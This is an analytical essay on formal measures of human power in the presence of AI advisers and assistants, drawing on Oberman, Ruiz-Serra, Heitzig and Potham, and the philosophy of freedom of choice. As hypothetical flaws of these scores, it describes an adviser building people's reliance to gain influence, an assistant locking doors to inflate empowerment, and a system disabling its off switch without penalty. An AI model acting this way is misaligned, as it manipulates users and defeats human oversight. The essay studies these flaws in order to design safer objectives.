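Oberman measures human power by guarantees, in a model where the other agent is an AI adviser that can only send messages. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise acts on their own plan. Oberman calls $\varepsilon$ the *influence coefficient*. At $\varepsilon=0$ the person ignores the adviser, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the adviser is in full control. For a utility function $u$ and a starting state $x$, the person's guaranteed value is

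$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is the person's own plan and $\sigma$ is the adviser's rule for choosing messages. The person's power is the whole family of these values, one for each utility function. One situation gives at least as much power as another if every guarantee is at least as high, which at $\varepsilon=0$ is the dominance order.

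In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser can recommend either. The person can guarantee $1-\varepsilon$ per round, or 0.7 if they follow the adviser 30 per cent of the time. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 every round, but the guarantee is still 0.7 because they couldn't resist if the adviser started recommending the easy one. Oberman presents this as a deliberate moral choice and links it to Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people subject to another's arbitrary will are unfree even if nobody interferes with them.

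Oberman's central lemma is that as $\varepsilon$ rises, the adviser can still bring about everything it could before, and possibly more, while each of the person's guarantees falls or stays the same. The lemma requires the *echo condition*, which is that for any action the person could take, the adviser has messages that recommend that action and lead to the same results. "Carry on as you were" is one such message.

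To see why the lemma holds, suppose the person's compliance rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The adviser can send its old messages 40 per cent of the time and, for the rest, recommend whatever the person's own plan would have them do. The person then follows the old messages in $0.5\times0.4=20$ per cent of rounds and does as they would have done anyway in the other 80 per cent, exactly as before. In general, let $H$ be the distribution of actions and next states under the person's own plan, and $Q$ the distribution that the old messages produce. For $\varepsilon'>\varepsilon$,

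$$(1-\varepsilon')H+\varepsilon'\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}Q+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}\Big)H\right]=(1-\varepsilon)H+\varepsilon Q.$$

The adviser's reachable set at $\varepsilon'$ therefore contains its reachable set at $\varepsilon$. The person's guarantee is a minimum over what the adviser can do, so enlarging the adviser's set can't raise the guarantee. This is the same max-min argument, except that the other player gains the options.

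### Why the lemma needs both conditions

Without the echo condition, more influence can leave an agent worse off. Oberman considers an adviser that wants a person to do A but can only say "do B". The more closely the person follows this advice, the less often the adviser gets what it wants.

The person's guarantee can also rise with influence when the echo condition does not hold. Suppose a navigation app can recommend only one route, which gets a driver to work on time on 90 per cent of days, while the driver's own route does so on 50 per cent. The more the driver relies on the app, the closer the guarantee gets to 0.9. If the app could also recommend the driver's own route, it could withhold the better one, and the guarantee could never exceed 0.5. Under the echo condition, good advice never raises a guarantee, for the same reason that better medicine didn't raise the patient's. Oberman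 considers the condition realistic for a language model, which can produce any text of bounded length.

The lemma also requires that the person's own plan ignore the messages. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route, but Oberman's model leaves out this response. The proof fails for such a driver because the adviser's extra echoes change what the driver can infer, which changes what the driver does when not following instructions. A person who uses the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who ignores them, and the two guarantees are equal when $\varepsilon$ is 0 or 1. Whether the guarantee falls steadily between those values is an open question.

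The size of the loss depends on whether the adviser can do lasting damage. Oberman proves that the loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this limit is 5, out of a possible total of 10. The person choosing between hard and easy tasks loses 0.5, because each round starts afresh. In another of Oberman's examples, the adviser can steer the person into a worthless state that the person can never leave, and the loss is about 3.1.

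The lemma compares fixed values of $\varepsilon$, but Oberman also lets the adviser's influence grow as its messages build up reliance over time. In one calculation, an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to build reliance if a reset wipes it out every 16 rounds, but not if the reset comes every 15.

### A new option for the person is a new option for the adviser

The echo condition has a consequence for inclusion itself. Guarantees respect inclusion only if the other player's options stay the same, but an adviser that can recommend anything the person could do gains a new recommendation whenever the person gains a new action. If the choice has no lasting effects and the adviser can recommend any action but do nothing else, the person's guarantee per round is

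$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\max_a u(a)+\varepsilon\,\min_a u(a).$$

Suppose someone who follows advice 30 per cent of the time has two actions, worth 1 and 0.5. The guarantee is 0.85. Then they gain a third action, transferring all their savings by phone, which is worth 0. They would never do this on their own, but the adviser can tell them to, so the guarantee falls to 0.7.

Averaging over goals doesn't remove the problem. Suppose rewards in Small and Large are independent and uniform, and an adviser can recommend any exit. The best reward averages 2/3 in Small and 3/4 in Large, as before, and the worst averages 1/3 and 1/4, so the average guarantee is $(2-\varepsilon)/3$ in Small and $(3-2\varepsilon)/4$ in Large. Large is higher only if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A person who follows the adviser more than half the time can guarantee less, on average, with three exits than with two.

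## Whether an unwanted or harmful option should count

Being able to transfer all one's savings by phone is dangerous for someone who sometimes obeys an untrustworthy adviser. If the person instead always chooses well, and nobody else reacts to their having this option, it is simply one they would never use. The weak inclusion axiom requires only that gaining the option not reduce their power, while the strict axiom requires that it increase their power.

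People disagree about whether an unwanted option should count. According to Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, economists normally rank menus by their best options. Adding an unwanted option doesn't change a menu's rank under that approach, but it raises the menu's score if the measure counts options.

Lahiri's *Justifiable Preferences for Freedom of Choice* gives an example in which adding an option might reduce freedom of choice. One menu contains only a cup of tea in the morning, and another also includes being "beheaded at dawn". Lahiri, who gives no source for the example, thinks it makes the weak axiom doubtful, but sees no such problem if the extra option is coffee.

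Someone who can simply choose tea loses nothing when execution is added to the menu. The longer menu sounds worse because we imagine choosing execution by mistake, or someone else doing the choosing, such as the mortal enemy in an example of Foster's. Lahiri's example of tea and execution is more troubling for the strict axiom, which implies that adding execution makes the tea drinker more powerful.

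In *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005) develop rankings in which an extra option can lower the score. One of their rules subtracts the number of options a person doesn't know well from the number they do, so an unfamiliar brand on a supermarket shelf lowers the shopper's score by one. They argue that such options annoy people, who must either gather information about them or worry about choosing badly. But the shopper can ignore the new brand and still buy everything they could before, so this rule measures how easy it is to choose as well as what the shopper can choose. A simpler rule counts only the known options, so the unfamiliar brand leaves the score unchanged.

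### Sen's objection to counting

In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen replied to a collection of essays that included Pattanaik and Xu's theorem on counting. In Foster's version of Sen's objection, one menu has three options that everyone considers great, terrific and wonderful, another has three that everyone considers bad, awful and dismal, and counting ranks the two menus equal.

The objection also applies to adding options. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of someone who can have a car and then gets the option of a similar car with a defective gearbox. Sen says this person's opportunities haven't strictly expanded but aren't any worse either. This judgment contradicts the strict axiom but is consistent with the weak one. Gustafsson notes that Sen elsewhere allows that some new options are burdens a person would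 have reason to turn down. For example, an option might be morally obligatory and require a great sacrifice.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that even clearly inferior options add value. Someone who chooses the best of ten options is responsible for refusing the other nine, while someone with only the best option has nothing to refuse. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employee who gains the right to cut her own salary by any amount. Nobody is pressing her to use this right, but it seems implausible that having it is good for her in itself.

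This is a good reply if we are asking what is valuable, but it is weaker if we are asking what the employee can bring about, since she can now bring about a lower salary and couldn't before. As with best and actual choice, whether to count such options depends on what the score is for. An AI system's new ability may look pointless but suit a goal that nobody has thought of, whereas there is less reason to credit people with thousands of ways to be worse off.

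### Preferences a reasonable person might have

One response to Sen's objection, which Peter Jones and Robert Sugden took in 1982, is to count an option only if a reasonable person might want it. In their example, which Gustafsson recounts, a prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who steps outside. The prisoners gain an option that no reasonable person would take. Pattanaik and Xu adopted a similar condition in 1998, under which adding an option doesn't increase freedom if every reasonable preference ranks it strictly below something already available.

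The obvious way to apply this idea, counting the options that some reasonable person would pick, breaks the weak axiom. Suppose someone can buy insurance or go without. Reasonable people disagree about which is better, so both options count and the score is 2. If the person is then also offered the same insurance for free, every reasonable person would prefer that to the other two options. The score falls to 1, although the person has gained an option and lost none.

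Gustafsson uses this example to show that four plausible conditions conflict:

- Adding an option never makes a menu worse.
- Adding options that are worse than something already on the menu never makes it better.
- Two options that reasonable people might rank either way are better than one of them alone.
- All menus with a single option tie.

By the first two conditions, free insurance alone ties with the menu of all three options. By the first condition again, the full menu is at least as good as the choice between buying and going without. By the third, that choice is better than having to buy. So free insurance alone must rank above having to buy insurance, which contradicts the fourth condition. (The argument also assumes that the ranking is transitive.)

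Every score must violate at least one of these conditions. To compare some of them, suppose that half of people value buying insurance at 2 and going without at 1, the other half have the reverse values, and everyone values free insurance at 3.

| Score | Must buy | Must take free | Buy or go without | All three | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Inferior options add nothing |
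| Options someone reasonable would pick | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Additions do no harm |
| Expected best choice | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Single options tie |
| Effective options | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Single options tie |

The last row uses Foster's proposed count. It includes an option, whether or not that option is on the menu, if under every reasonable preference the menu has something at least as good. Enlarging a menu can't remove any option from the count, so it satisfies the weak axiom. If every ranking of the options is reasonable, the count equals the number of options on the menu.

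Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value in itself, and gives up the condition that two options are better than one. For measures of power, the table shows that ignoring inferior options while keeping the weak axiom means ranking some people who have no choice above others who also have none. Any score that ignores options nobody wants will therefore find it hard to avoid Oberman's objection to POWER, that a dead end with a high reward scores well although the agent controls nothing.

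Whoever decides which preferences are reasonable has a lot of influence over the score. If an AI system's designers assume that no reasonable person would want to switch it off, the system could disable its off switch without lowering the score. Expected best choice has the same weakness if its distribution over goals assigns zero probability to wanting the system switched off.

### Options whose removal would matter

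In another approach, Clemens Puppe (1996) called an option *essential* to a menu if removing it would reduce the person's freedom, and required every menu to have at least one essential option. Puppe and Xu build a full comparison of menus from this idea in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, and describe the weak inclusion axiom as uncontroversial.

The rule compares two menus by pooling their options, finding those that are essential to the pool, and counting how many of these each menu contains. If one menu contains the other, the pool is the larger menu, which therefore has every essential option. The smaller menu can't have more, so the weak axiom holds. The strict axiom fails whenever the extra options are inessential, like the car with the bad gearbox. If every option is always essential, the rule reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's original count.

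Interpreting "essential" as "best under some reasonable preference" brings back the earlier approach. Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 rule uses a slightly different test, counting an option if someone reasonable would pick it from its own menu and would also pick it from the rival menu once it was added there. This rule also satisfies the weak axiom. If one menu contains the other, all the larger menu's possible best choices pass both tests, and any option in the smaller menu that passes is one of those choices.

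Pooling prevents the free insurance from lowering the score, but it can make the ranking go in circles. Suppose a fast train is better than each of three slow trains under every reasonable preference, while reasonable people might rank two buses anywhere. Without the fast train, someone might also prefer any of the slow ones. Then:

1. The three slow trains beat the two buses, by 3 to 2.
2. The two buses beat the fast train, by 2 to 1.
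3. The fast train beats the three slow trains, by 1 to 0.

Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure and prove that their rule avoids such cycles only under very restrictive conditions. The cycles can't arise when one menu contains the next, but they make the rule unsuitable as a numerical score.

Removing options one at a time can also mislead. Someone with two identical keys can still get in if they lose either one, so neither key is essential, but losing both would lock them out. Puppe's requirement that every menu have an essential option rules this case out, so we have to merge duplicates before applying the test.

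Puppe and Xu also assume that an option essential to a large menu is essential to any smaller menu that includes it. Empowerment violates this assumption. In an earlier example, a noisy action added nothing to an agent's two original actions but became useful after the agent gained two more. An assistant using empowerment to identify dispensable options could therefore discard one that would have mattered later.

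### Seven switches or four rooms

An AI system that tries to increase human power might supply whichever options raise the score most easily, so whether to count unwanted options is a practical question. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person's goal is to be in one of the rooms, but the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. The person then has three steps.

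If the switches work, the person can flip any one of them or wait at each step. That gives eight choices, three times over, and $8^3=512$ distinguishable histories. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives $4\times3+1=13$ histories. Empowerment over whole trajectories is the logarithm of the number of histories:

| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goals the person can attain |
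|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 4 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would lock all the doors and leave the person flipping switches. This holds even if we count only the final states after three steps and not the routes to them, since the switches allow 64 final states (6 bits) and the doors allow five (2.32 bits). With more switches and more steps, the gap in trajectory empowerment grows without limit.

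This example does not violate the inclusion axiom, because neither set of futures contains the other. The person can't enter any room when the switches are on, or flip any switch when the doors are on. The axiom therefore doesn't rank the two arrangements by how much power they give the person, even though one of them prevents the person from achieving any goal they might have.

The axiom would apply if the assistant could make everything work at once, since the person could then do anything that either arrangement allows. If the switches also work from inside the rooms, there are 1,280 possible histories, for an empowerment of 10.32 bits, and all four goals are attainable. Every score that satisfies the axiom ranks this arrangement at least as high as the other two. The harm in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example comes from the trade-off between arrangements, which the axiom does not settle.

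The problem gets worse if inclusion also covers relabelled copies. We can rename each room as the board with one particular switch flipped. Waiting and then entering a room becomes waiting and then flipping a switch, which the person can do when the switches work. The futures with switches therefore contain a copy of the futures with doors. With independent uniform rewards on every state, POWER also ranks the switches higher. This ranking reverses only if the distribution over goals reflects that people care about the rooms.

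Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe an assistant that swaps the effects of two controls. Before the swap, a person attains either of two goals 90 per cent of the time. Afterwards, if they keep using the controls in the old way, they never attain the goal they want. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because an observer can still learn just as much about the person's goal from their path. The set of available futures also stays the same, so a score that obeys the weak axiom can't change. The goal-attainment score does change, because it uses a model of what the person will do.

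A simulation tested how often empowerment and goal revelation are highest in different states when there are no useless switches. It used 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8 per cent of environments. The disagreements were usually small, since the state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement was weaker with more actions and outcomes.

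The axiom would have settled almost none of these comparisons, because the convex hull of eight random distributions very rarely contains another eight. This matters less here than in the example with the switches, because every outcome is something the person might want.

### Removing a dangerous option

When the axiom does apply, it can give an AI system the wrong incentive. Let $F$ be a person's future set and $c$ a dangerous option in it. The set without $c$ lies inside the set with it, so the weak axiom implies

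$$M(F\setminus\{c\})\ \le\ M(F).$$

Removing a harmful option never raises the power score, and under the strict axiom it always lowers it. An AI system that maximised such a score from moment to moment would have no reason to remove a poison someone had left in the kitchen, and might have a reason to supply one.

The goal-attainment score can rise when a person gains a harmful option. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires every state in the model, however bad, to satisfy at least one possible goal. Suppose a person can attain three goals for certain, and a new button lets them cause a permanent disaster that satisfies a fourth. Their score rises from 1.585 bits to 2 bits. If we deleted the fourth goal, the button would leave the score unchanged, and the AI system would still gain nothing by removing the button.

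Things can be different when the danger is to other people. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores $I_h$ of everyone in a population into

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

which gives most weight to people with little power. Take $\xi=1$ and two people who can each attain four goals, so that $P$ is 1 bit. A weapon lets one of them attain eight goals but leaves the other with two. Then $P$ falls to about 0.68 bits, and confiscating the weapon would raise it again. This is consistent with inclusion, because the weapon shrinks the second person's future set. The weapon can lower $P$ before anyone fires it, since each person's prospects depend on what the others would do, averaged over the goals those others might have.

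### Losses that come later

The natural reply to the dangerous button problem is that an AI system should look ahead. Pressing the button would destroy the person's later options, so a score that covers the future will be lower if the person is likely to press it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score only one state at a time, but they note that adding up scores over the states an AI system visits could change how its policies compare.

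Heitzig and Potham's long-term score does look ahead:

$$L=-\log_2\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,2^{-\eta P(s_k)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps from now, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ control how strongly the score reacts to periods of low power and to bad luck. A smaller sum gives a higher score. For one person, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, each step adds one divided by the effective number of goals the person can attain. That is 1/3 per step without the button, 1/4 with it, and 1 after the disaster, when only one goal is left.

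Suppose the person presses the button by mistake with probability $q$ at each step, and ignore the small effect of this on their current score. Keeping the button saves $1/3-1/4=1/12$ per step. A mistake costs $1-1/3=2/3$ at every later step, compared with having removed the button. The two balance when

$$\frac1{12}=q\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac23,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1-\gamma}{8\gamma}.$$

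At $\gamma=0.9$, removing the button raises the long-term score if the chance of a mistake is above about 1.4 per cent per step. With $\eta=2$, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent. If the person has a hundred other goals instead of three, the threshold is about 0.001 per cent, because one more goal makes little difference to the sum. So the reply can work very well, especially for people who already have many options.

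Looking ahead works because the long-term score allows for mistakes. If the person always followed the plan with the best long-term score, the score would obey inclusion again. After gaining the button, they could still follow their old plan and have at least as much power at each point along it as before. Looking ahead therefore helps only if the model predicts that someone will use the option. Heitzig and Potham's system does not infer people's actual goals, so its designers would still need some way to estimate how common the wish to press the button is.

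The reply also fails when the disaster is far enough away. Suppose pressing the button has no effect for another 20 steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, the long-term score is then slightly higher with the button than without it, even if the person is certain to press it at once. The extra goal counts immediately, while discounting reduces the weight of the disaster to about an eighth. A discount rate closer to 1 would fix this case, but a long enough delay would bring the problem back.

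Some harms don't reduce anyone's options. A button that caused a day of agony but left the person's later abilities intact would lower the long-term score only by what they couldn't do that day. A permanent disaster that leaves the person with one attainable goal adds 1 per step, whether they are comfortable or in constant pain. Heitzig and Potham's formula measures lost power, so it can't measure other kinds of harm.

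The model also has to keep counting people who die as people with no power, for as long as they would otherwise have lived. Each person adds a positive amount to the sum inside $P$, so dropping someone from the population when they die would raise the score. If the model stopped at the moment of a disaster, the later steps would add nothing, and the disaster would also raise the score.

Even when all of this works, the long-term score treats wanted and unwanted options the same. Someone with a hundred other goals might love riding a motorcycle, but by the same calculation, the AI system would raise the score by taking the motorcycle away if the chance of a permanently disabling crash were above about 0.001 per cent per step. To remove the poison and leave the motorcycle, the system would need information about which of the two the person wants.
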